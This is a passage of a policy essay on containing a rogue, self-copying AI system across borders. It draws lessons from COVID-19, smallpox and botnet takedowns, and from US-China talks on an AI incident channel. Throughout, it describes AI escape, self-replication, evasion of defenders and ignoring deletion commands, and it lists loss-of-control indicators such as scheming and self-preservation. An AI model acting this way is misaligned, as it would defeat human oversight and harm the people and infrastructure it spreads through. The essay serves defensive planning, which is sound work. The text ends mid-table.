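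New Zealand was the most successful case of suppression, and its success did not depend on any agreement with China or anyone else. By the end of 2021, about 50 of its five million people had died of COVID-19. For most of that time, New Zealanders could go to work, school and concerts normally while much of the world was in and out of lockdown.

But the closed border almost eliminated foreign tourism, one of New Zealand's largest sources of export income, for two years. The economy shrank by about a tenth in the quarter of the first lockdown, although it recovered quickly. Thousands of New Zealanders abroad could not get a place in a quarantine hotel, and in 2022 the High Court ruled that the system had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to return.

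The more contagious Delta variant arrived in August 2021, and a lockdown in Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, failed to eliminate it. The government gave up on elimination in October and relied increasingly on vaccination. By the time the Omicron variant spread widely in early 2022, about nine in ten people aged 12 or over had had two doses. More than 2,000 people died of COVID-19 that year, but far more would have died without the vaccine. The borders reopened fully at the end of July.

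New Zealand suppressed the virus alone until other countries had developed a vaccine. It mainly used the one from Pfizer and BioNTech, who designed it from the genome that Zhang and Holmes had released. So even the most successful example of acting behind closed borders depended on technical information from China. A country suppressing an AI system would also need a remedy, such as a patch for the flaws that copies exploit, or it would have to keep up its defences indefinitely.

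New Zealand also had advantages that the United States would lack in an AI outbreak. It is an island country, and it could keep people out while letting goods in, whereas copies of an AI system would arrive in ordinary network traffic. A few well-guarded networks, such as those of power companies, could isolate themselves more as New Zealand did, by disconnecting from the internet for months if they had prepared for it.

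### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the WHO's annual assembly that governments eradicate it worldwide. The Soviet Union had walked out of the WHO in 1949 and only recently returned.

The campaign had little money until 1967, when the WHO expanded it and put an American, Donald Henderson, in charge. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived tropical heat. The American Centers for Disease Control ran the work in 20 countries in West and Central Africa. At first the aim was to vaccinate nearly everyone, but teams found they could stop transmission with fewer doses by finding cases and vaccinating the people around each one. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

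Wealthy countries could not safely stop guarding against smallpox until every country, including the poorest, was free of it, because travellers could carry it back from any that was not. The United States had its last outbreak in 1949, but it went on vaccinating children and checking travellers for more than two decades. Suppressing the disease in this way cost the United States far more each year than it spent on eradication.

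The United States and the Soviet Union had reasons to cooperate on smallpox that might not apply to AI. Both wanted the disease gone, and neither expected to gain if it persisted in the other's territory. The vaccine was old technology, so sharing it revealed no secrets. The work was slow and mostly took place in other countries, so Soviet and American officials did not have to inspect each other's facilities. In the earlier two-player example, this corresponds to a case where a player gains almost nothing by withholding help.

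The United States and the Soviet Union could work together to eradicate smallpox without being honest about everything. While the Soviet Union was donating vaccine, its military was secretly developing the virus as a weapon for possible use against the United States.

China eliminated smallpox in the 1960s with its own vaccination programme, in parallel with the international campaign. The government in Beijing was outside the WHO until 1972, and it needed no agreement with other countries to remove the disease. Confirming the removal did require agreement, because the WHO needed China's records before it could declare the whole world free of smallpox. The WHO sent experts to China in 1979.

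### The pandemic rules in 2026

COVID-19 led governments to strengthen the International Health Regulations on paper, but it also led the United States to leave the WHO, which administers them. The 2024 amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025. The United States had already rejected them in Kennedy and Rubio's *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (2025), and it left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In its *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, HHS blames the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence. The United States ended contributions that had averaged around $680 million a year, recalled its staff and stopped taking part in WHO technical groups.

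China is still a member of the WHO, which the United States has left. If a new disease appeared in China, Beijing would have to notify the WHO, and American officials might hear of it later or through allies. HHS promises that the United States will lead on global health by dealing with partners directly. The smallpox campaign, which HHS cites as an example of American leadership, ran through the WHO, and the Soviet Union donated the most vaccine.

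The WHO's remaining members adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but it cannot take effect until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that negotiators have disagreed on the annex since July 2025. After another round of talks in November, they were aiming to finish in time for the WHO's assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

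African countries want sharing the benefits to have the same weight as access to pathogens. They propose that samples and data stay under the control of the country or region that provides them, and that manufacturers sign contracts before using them. Pakistan's delegate argued that countries "will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back".

The same dispute could arise over an escaped AI system. If a Chinese laboratory captured a copy, it might ask what it would get for sharing its analysis, and American developers might ask the same about their signatures. A fast outbreak would leave no time to settle this, so the two countries would need at least a rough bargain beforehand.

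### How copies differ from viruses

The largest difference may be speed. In the estimates by Lai and colleagues, a week's delay roughly tripled the number of cases. If every copy of an AI system made another each hour, as in the slower Palisade tests, the number would triple in about an hour and a half. After 24 hours, the time limit in the health regulations, one copy would have become more than 16 million, if there were enough hosts. Having to find targets would slow this growth a great deal. At the invented rate used earlier, with each copy making another every two days, the number would grow by only about 65% in a day, and a 24-hour deadline would be quite useful. A rule for AI incidents should still require a first message well before the sender has finished assessing what happened.

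The virus took more than a year to produce variants that New Zealand could not keep out. An adversarial AI system could change its methods within hours, so defenders would need to send each other new signatures frequently, just as drug companies update vaccines. Posting the virus's genome openly was right, but it might be better to share signatures privately at first, because the AI system could read public ones too.

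Stored copies make an AI system harder to eradicate than smallpox, which had no animal hosts and left visible marks on almost everyone who caught it. Even so, smallpox killed one more person after the last natural case. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, caught it in 1978 in a University of Birmingham building that contained a laboratory working with the virus. The United States and Russia both still keep samples. A disk holding a model's weights is much easier to hide than a freezer of virus, and somebody could copy it without leaving any sign.

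The main advantage for defenders is that copies of the AI system need suitable hardware, while COVID-19 could infect almost anyone. A cloud company can also switch off a machine, wipe it, patch the flaw and put it back into service, which has no equivalent in treating patients. If copies had spread through Chinese data centres, Chinese companies could therefore clear them much faster than the authorities cleared COVID-19 from Wuhan, provided that somebody told them what to look for.

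## What computer worms and botnets show about cleaning up across borders

Worms and botnets are the closest precedents for a spreading AI system, because they also involve software that copies itself across borders. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and a botnet is a network of infected computers that somebody controls remotely. Defenders have often cut botnets off from the people running them, sometimes with hardly any help from governments, but they have been much worse at cleaning the infected machines.

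### Conficker and China's registry

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw it used four weeks earlier, but many people had not installed it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites measurements by the research institute SRI International of how fast the worm spread. Within 15 hours, the number of infected computers probing SRI's monitoring network rose from 3,000 to 115,000 an hour, doubling about every three hours. A year later, between 5 and 13 million computers had the worm, in nearly every country.

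Every day, each computer infected with the Conficker worm generated the same list of 250 domain names and contacted them for instructions. Conficker's author had to register only one of these names to control the machines, so defenders had to block all 250. But researchers worked out how the worm generated the names, which let them calculate each day's list in advance.

Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the registries that manage domain names formed a working group to register or block the names first. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees. Governments did little. One member of the group described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

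From January 2009 some of the domain names ended in .cn, so the group needed help from China's registry, CNNIC, which has close ties to the government. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that ICANN staff helped researchers contact CNNIC. The group expected difficulties, but the Chinese authorities replied soon after a public holiday ended and agreed to block the names. They also took over some names that already had owners, apparently without investigating them first. By 12 February Microsoft had publicly named CNNIC as a partner.

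This is encouraging evidence that Chinese organisations would help against a program spreading out of control, but the request was easy to grant. CNNIC only had to block a list of names, without revealing anything, and the people asking were mostly engineers and companies. Some members of the group thought that the international effort would have become politicised if the US government had led it. Sharing data was harder. China itself collected the data on traffic to the names it blocked, and The Rendon Group reports that attempts to exchange data between China and the United States caused conflict.

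The worm's author responded with new versions. Four days after the group went public, researchers found one that could receive updates without contacting a listed domain. The next version generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 countries' domains, and the group had less than three weeks to recruit the registries. Most agreed to help, though a few wanted court orders and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

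Because of human error, the group missed a few of the original version's names in March, and nearly a million machines were soon running the new version. Every machine with the original version tried all 250 names each day, so one missed name could reach any of them that was online. Machines with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000, so one missed name would reach about 1% of them in a day. But they could also pass updates directly to one another, and in April the worm's author used this to install fake antivirus software, apparently for a criminal group.

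The working group considers blocking the domains a success because the worm's author never regained control of most of the older infections. That assessment may be generous, since the Rendon Group based its history on interviews with 15 of the working group's members, who also reviewed a draft. The Rendon Group concedes that the worm's author does not seem to have tried very hard to regain control. Still, millions of machines remained infected for years without receiving new instructions.

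### Conficker after six years

Members of the working group were much harsher about the clean-up, which some called an "absolute failure". *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after it appeared.

They used records from the group's sinkhole, a set of servers that infected machines contacted in place of the author's. The records ran from February 2009 to September 2014, and the study compared 62 countries. In each, infections grew, levelled off and then declined by a roughly constant percentage. The decline followed the equation

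$$\text{infections}(t) = H e^{-\gamma(t - t_P)}$$

where H is the peak number of infections, t<sub>P</sub> the week of the peak, and γ the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year and took about a year and a half to halve. In the earlier two-region example, adequate removal in region B halved the number of copies every week.

Six of the countries (Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) had national centres that collected data on infected machines, alerted internet providers and helped customers to clean their computers. The centres had no visible effect on how fast infections declined. If they made no difference, chance alone would still produce, more than half the time, a gap between countries with and without centres at least as large as the one observed. With only six such countries, though, the test could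 have missed a modest benefit.

Other differences between countries mattered more. At the peak, countries with high rates of software piracy had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with low rates, after allowing for their level of technological development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so part of the apparent clean-up was probably people replacing their computers. Finland, which had been notifying the owners of infected machines since 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

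Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its author had lost control of it, and they would probably take an active AI system more seriously. But neglected Conficker machines were still a risk. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with Gameover Zeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in records of Conficker infections. The overlap was 6% when Asghari and colleagues compared the lists day by day. Asghari told CIO that the remaining victims "might remain infected forever" (*Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*).

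China's figures show that another country's clean-up can be hard to judge from outside. Recorded infections in China fell steeply near the end of 2010, but Asghari and colleagues suspect that many Chinese machines had moved to a newer type of internet address, which the sinkhole could not detect.

### WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017. It used a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about and hackers had leaked. IBTimes UK reported attacks in more than 70 countries that weekend, and later counts reached about 150 countries and more than 200,000 computers. British hospitals turned patients away, and the worm also hit universities and petrol stations in China.

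Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, obtained a sample that day and noticed that it contacted an unregistered domain name. He registered the name to track infections, as he had with thousands of others. His account, MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), describes how a colleague told him that registering the name had set off the encryption, while another researcher reported that it had stopped the worm. Hutchins tested the sample with and without access to the domain and found that it encrypted files only when it could not connect.

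Hutchins thinks the worm's creators meant the check to detect researchers. Some testing environments answer every request, even for a domain that does not exist, so the worm was written to quit if it got an answer. Once Hutchins registered the domain, infected computers everywhere got an answer, so the worm quit.

Stopping the worm required no agreement between governments, although a threat-sharing service run by Britain's cybersecurity agency had alerted Hutchins, and the FBI helped to notify victims abroad. It also did not require attribution, since the United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea only seven months later. That is encouraging for an AI outbreak whose origin is unclear.

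But Hutchins had been lucky, and he warned that the attackers could remove the check and start again. On 15 May, researchers found a new sample that used a different domain, and they stopped it the same way, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017). Unpatched computers remained vulnerable, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

### Gameover Zeus and Emotet

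Gameover Zeus stole banking passwords from 500,000 to a million infected computers. It was harder to disrupt than Conficker's first version because the infected computers passed instructions to one another. In 2014 the FBI, police from more than ten other countries and several security companies sent these computers false lists of machines to contact, which redirected them to servers the defenders controlled. Ukrainian police had already copied some of the criminals' servers.

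The coalition succeeded without Russia's help, but the main suspect, Evgeniy Bogachev, stayed free there despite a $3 million American reward. Within weeks somebody was spreading a new version, though it never grew as large as the original. Asghari and colleagues call the operation a "tug of war" rather than a definitive takedown.

Emotet infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to them. In January 2021, police from eight countries, including Ukraine but not Russia, took over its servers and replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file as if it were an ordinary update. It cut the computers off from the criminals and, in April, removed Emotet.

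The police file reached only machines that requested an update. According to an FBI affidavit from February 2021, about 2,000 American computers had received it in three and a half weeks, while thousands of others known to have been infected had not (US Department of Justice, 2021). That November, Emotet's operators rebuilt the network with help from TrickBot, a criminal group based largely in Russia.

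The coalitions could disrupt both networks from outside Russia, and ten months without Emotet was valuable. But people beyond the coalitions' reach could start again, and in an AI outbreak, any surviving copies could do so without a human operator.

### PlugX, country by country

PlugX is a family of spying software that Chinese state hackers have used for years. The US government says Beijing paid a group called Mustang Panda to develop one version. From about 2020, a version of PlugX spread by itself through flash drives, and it kept spreading around the world even after its operators had apparently abandoned the server that controlled it.

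In September 2023, researchers at the French company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7. Infected machines at 90,000 to 100,000 addresses contacted it each day. Over six months, the total reached 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). The larger figure overstates the number of machines, because one machine can use many addresses.

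The PlugX worm had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could trigger it on every infected computer that made contact, in any country, by sending the same short reply. Sekoia instead proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities would decide whether to clean the machines on their own networks.

France and Europol began the operation in July 2024. SC Media's *Joint France, Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections* reports that about a hundred organisations in six European countries were among the first to benefit. Sekoia built a website where national authorities could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm and ten went ahead. The campaign sent the removal command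 to 5,539 addresses.

The FBI tested the command to make sure it did no other damage, then obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the FBI cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. The FBI did not tell the owners beforehand, because the hackers might have changed the malware in response, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

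Even if none of the American machines were among Sekoia's 5,539 addresses, the operation reached only about a tenth as many addresses as had been contacting the server each day. It also left the worm on many flash drives. The researchers had a second method that could clean a drive, but it worked only while the drive was plugged in and required altering people's files.

SC Media's *Infections with abandoned PlugX USB worm continue to be prevalent* lists China among the five most infected countries. To accept Sekoia's offer, the Chinese government would have had to let a French company delete a program that the US government says China paid for. The other countries did not need China's permission to clean their own machines, but their work did not remove the worm from machines in China.

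### Altering computers abroad

Deleting malware from somebody's computer without permission is usually a crime, even when it helps the owner. In the United States, police can get a warrant to do so. Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge authorise remote searches "within or outside that district" in some cases where the computers' location is hidden, and in some where hackers have damaged computers in at least five judicial districts. But the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth PlugX warrant limited its request to computers in the United States.

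Under international law, police generally need a foreign state's consent to act on its territory. Governments disagree about how this applies to remote operations. France considers that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids every such intrusion. China favours a broad view of sovereignty over its networks. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, allows some access to data abroad with the consent of a person entitled to disclose it. It gives no general right to delete programs, and China is not a member.

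In 2019 French police went further than the PlugX operation did. They took over a server in France that controlled a worm called Retadup, and used it to remove the worm from more than 850,000 computers. Most of the computers were in Latin America, and the police apparently did not ask each country first. Nobody seems to have objected strongly. The operation was less intrusive than breaking into the computers, because they had contacted the French server themselves.

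A government facing a catastrophe could also plead necessity. International law may excuse an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided that it does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Deleting copies of a rogue AI might qualify. But Beijing could dispute every part of this argument, and a legal defence made afterwards would not stop Chinese officials from mistaking the operation for an attack.

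Getting consent takes time, however. Ten months passed between when Sekoia took over the PlugX address and when the removals began. Governments that wanted to let one another delete copies of a rogue AI would have to agree on the terms before an outbreak.

### The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi

The United States and China have already promised to help each other against malicious activity online. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would:

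- respond promptly to requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity
- cooperate, as far as their own laws allowed, in investigating cybercrime and reducing malicious activity coming from their territory
- neither conduct nor knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit their companies
- hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year and set up a hotline for problems with requests.

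The second promise would cover much of what Washington might want in an AI outbreak. If copies of the AI system on Chinese servers were attacking American hospitals, American officials could ask Beijing to stop the activity, whether or not anyone in China had launched it. But the agreement was a political commitment rather than a binding treaty, and its reference to national laws made it easy for either government to refuse.

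Ministers had met three times by the end of 2016, and the two governments set up the hotline. Trump's officials reaffirmed the 2015 commitments in October 2017, but the dialogue then lapsed. There is no public record of the hotline helping to stop an outbreak. WannaCry, which hit both countries in 2017, would have been an obvious occasion to use it.

Most of the argument about compliance concerns the promise not to steal trade secrets. The American security company FireEye found that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from about 60 networks a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016, but the decline began in 2014, before the agreement. FireEye thought that American indictments of Chinese officers, public exposure and Xi's reorganisation of the military had contributed. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported new attempts to break into American companies within weeks of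 the agreement.

By 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its promise, and that December prosecutors charged two alleged members of a Chinese hacking group. Beijing denied the accusations. The agreement may have reduced commercial spying for a while, or it may have moved the spying to more careful hackers. It is hard to tell which from the public evidence.

This record is a reason to doubt Chinese promises to give up something valuable. It is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would remove a rogue AI, because stolen trade secrets benefit Chinese companies, while uncontrolled copies of the AI could attack them. The promises of assistance are more relevant, but there is far less public evidence on whether either government kept them.

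### From fixed code to an adaptive system

Defenders could often do without a hostile or uncooperative government when they had a channel that infected machines everywhere relied on.

| Case | What defenders achieved | Help they did without | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker | Kept the author from controlling most infected machines | Significant help from most governments | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |
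| WannaCry | Stopped the main version within a day | Any agreement between governments | Unpatched machines and later variants |
| Gameover Zeus | Took control from the operators | Russia's | Infected machines and a free suspect |
| Emotet | Shut the network down for ten months | Russia's | People able to rebuild it |
| PlugX | Removed the worm from thousands of machines | China's | Most infections and many flash drives |

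A rogue AI might have no such channel for orders. A Conficker machine without orders did little except try to infect others, so the working group could prevent most of the harm while leaving millions of machines infected. A copy of an AI system could keep making decisions after losing contact with every other copy. Defenders would therefore need to find and clean individual machines, which was the least successful part of the response to Conficker. In China, only the Chinese authorities or the machines' owners could lawfully do that.

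The system could also adapt faster than Conficker's author, who needed days or weeks to write each new version. Defenders might not be able to keep their messages private, since members of the working group worried that the author was reading their mailing list. An AI system would probably notice and correct a mistake like the one in WannaCry, and it would have no reason to obey a deletion command. It might also start several unrelated attacks to divide the defenders. The Conficker experts disagreed about whether they could have handled two such worms at once, and one thought the original Zeus malware had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

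Some shared channels might remain, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July or the public website from which a few Palisade agents downloaded weights. Blocking such channels could slow a real outbreak, and a Chinese registry or cloud company might agree to help as readily as CNNIC did. But an adaptive system would look for replacements, so defenders would need to repeat their requests for help every few days or even hours. If they waited for a public holiday to end, as the Conficker group did, they could lose most of the benefit.

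Conficker could run on almost any old Windows computer, whose owner might never notice it. Copies of a large AI model should be easier to clean up, because they would mostly need data centres. Smaller models on gaming computers would be harder to clean up, as Conficker was, because some owners would ignore warnings or get infected again. If the system could do serious harm with those smaller models, the Chinese authorities would also have to reach people at home, and national clean-up centres made no visible difference there against Conficker.

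## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what an incident channel would have to do

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither had said publicly which incidents it would cover, who would answer or how fast. Those details would determine whether the channel could help contain a spreading AI system, because defenders would need technical information within hours as well as reassurance about intentions.

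### From Woodside to Beijing

Biden and Xi first agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

At the Geneva talks, the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Chinese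 officials reportedly treated runaway AI as an academic question.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more sympathetic account, in which Beijing saw the talks partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate change. China's internet regulator and technology ministries took part in a supporting role, so China had people who understood the technology, but diplomats were in charge. Having diplomats in charge may be tolerable at a meeting, but it could add hours to every message during an outbreak.

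In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Asia Society describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the 2026 talks. The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump took office. After Mythos alarmed both governments, officials quietly explored an emergency channel for AI before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

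At the May summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Zhu reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). Bessent expected that within four to eight weeks the two sides would start discussing a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By July, however, they were planning their first AI talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

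### The September 2026 agreement

Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials during trade consultations in Manhattan on 20 September. It would cover AI incidents with possible national security implications, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". On 21 September, Stanciuc reported that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal.

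Beijing accepted within the week. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced it a day later in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

The two announcements are nearly identical, but the White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" in both places. The White House also described the dialogue as already established, with its next exchange due "by November 2026", while the ministry wrote that the two sides had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026".

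According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Xi also agreed to the term, although the Chinese ministry did not use it. The difference is probably harmless for now. But researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who read the American text that way could argue that it does not cover the July break-ins. Adding a sentence that defines the term would remove this risk.

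The Chinese ministry also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If copies of a rogue AI entered a military network, officials might then have two lines available. They would do best to send the same warning on both, so that soldiers and civilian officials did not act on different information.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level talks and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

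### What the agreement leaves open

Bessent described the channel in more detail at a gala in New York on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each government would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own country's models. They would also compare how they test models before release. But Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

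If each country warned only about its own models, the warnings would leave out systems that nobody could identify and open-weight models that someone in a third country had modified. A clause like the 1971 nuclear agreement's clause on unexplained interference would cover both.

The two governments would also have to agree on what makes an incident serious. In spring 2026 the United States nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely suggested that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. TechSpot reports that the claim came from a chatbot's inaccurate answer, and that military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. Nobody had lost control of an AI system, and an American official might regard the episode as an embarrassing intelligence error and keep quiet about it. Beijing,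 however, would probably want to hear about it more than about most escaped AI agents.

As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The American negotiator is Treasury Secretary Bessent, but other agencies test AI models and run emergency lines. His only promise about speed was that the notices would be prompt.

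Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA pointed out that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. By early December there was still no public sign that the incident channel had opened.

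### Four designs

In June 2024, a month after the Geneva talks, Ruhl proposed either a dedicated AI hotline or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, which comes close to an outbreak, China learns that an advanced AI system in a third country has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and it calls Washington with perhaps minutes left to act. Ruhl would model the agreement on the 1971 agreement, and might add advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Such notices would prevent some surprises but be much harder to negotiate, because they reveal what a country is building.

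Using the existing hotlines would take less time to arrange than setting up a new channel. Elmgren and Koh object that the people who staff them lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, and that neither government has procedures for handling one. This objection is decisive against using the hotlines to share technical information, but weaker against using them to say only that an attack was unintended, because understanding that message takes no technical expertise.

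Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a standing dialogue instead of a telephone line. Officials would use it to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review past incidents. Subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. That would prevent a repeat of Geneva, but the dialogue would still need a line staffed around the clock, because a committee cannot receive an alert at night.

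Elmgren and Koh provisionally propose such a line. It would be voluntary and carry factual, technical information. They would put it in civilian agencies because military links are more likely to suffer when relations worsen. They would also keep it in regular use between emergencies. The State Department could lead for the United States, as it already does for the nuclear risk reduction centre. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models under agreements with the main American developers, would supply the expertise. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead so that messages reached technical staff sooner.

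Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This sensibly excludes a model that gets slightly worse each month, but it could also exclude the first day of an outbreak, when five copies of a model are running on rented machines and have not yet hurt anyone. A warning would be most useful then. The definition would work better if it included events that could plausibly grow into such an emergency.

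They would also keep disputes about attribution off the line, since these would not help a duty officer. But the sender should at least be able to say that its government did not launch the system, because the recipient will want to know that first.

The Center for American Progress asked for five results from the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
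- a regular working group on pacing AI development
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

The September agreement promised the first and set a date for more talks. Of the other four, the definition matters most for an incident channel, and it may be hard to write because Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many different senses. The Center for American Progress also suggested that the Americans open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let the Chinese ask questions. Washington would have given up little by doing so, because OpenAI had already published much of the story.

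These designs mostly complement one another. The standing dialogue could produce the definitions, the civilian line could carry the warnings, and a clause modelled on the 1971 agreement could cover incidents of unknown origin.

### Warning levels as a trigger

Officials are more likely to send a warning in time if they have agreed in advance on what should trigger it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, propose five warning levels above a baseline of zero. They assign a level by looking for seven kinds of behaviour, which they call indicators:

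- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

The levels were designed to help governments and companies monitor risk, and were not proposed for a US-China channel. The last column of the table shows one way to adapt them for that use.

| Level | Evidence | Possible use of the channel |
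| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No indicators anywhere | Test messages |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | Discussion at the regular dialogue |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing the same way | Routine written summary |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern | Written notice within a day |
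| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm | Immediate alert with technical details |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale | Continuous updates and contact between leaders |

These criteria leave room for disagreement about the July break-in at Hugging Face. An official who wanted to play it down could call it level 1, because the agents were taking part in a controlled test. It could also be level 2, because it was an isolated incident, or level 4, because it did measurable harm to another company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and two governments with different interests would probably disagree about it.

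The higher levels may also come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. Some criteria would take investigators weeks to establish, because they require showing that a model schemed or deliberately hid its intentions.

A simpler trigger would be better for a spreading system. A government should send an alert as soon as it has good reason to think that a copy is running on a host the system's developer cannot shut down, regardless of the system's goals or how little harm it has done. The five levels would still help governments decide what to discuss when there is no emergency.

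### An invented outbreak, message by message

Suppose an American developer discovers one Saturday that somebody or something has copied the weights of one of its models to outside machines. The developer locks its systems and tells the US government. Logs show transfers to rented servers in the United States and Europe and to several addresses in China. Forty copies are already running in China without anyone's knowledge.

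| When | Message | What it must contain | What the sender can withhold | What the receiver does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 2 | Washington warns Beijing | That an AI system has escaped and nobody ordered it to; the time of escape; the Chinese addresses; a contact person | The developer's name and how the system got out | Acknowledges, tells its military and its internet regulator, and checks the addresses |
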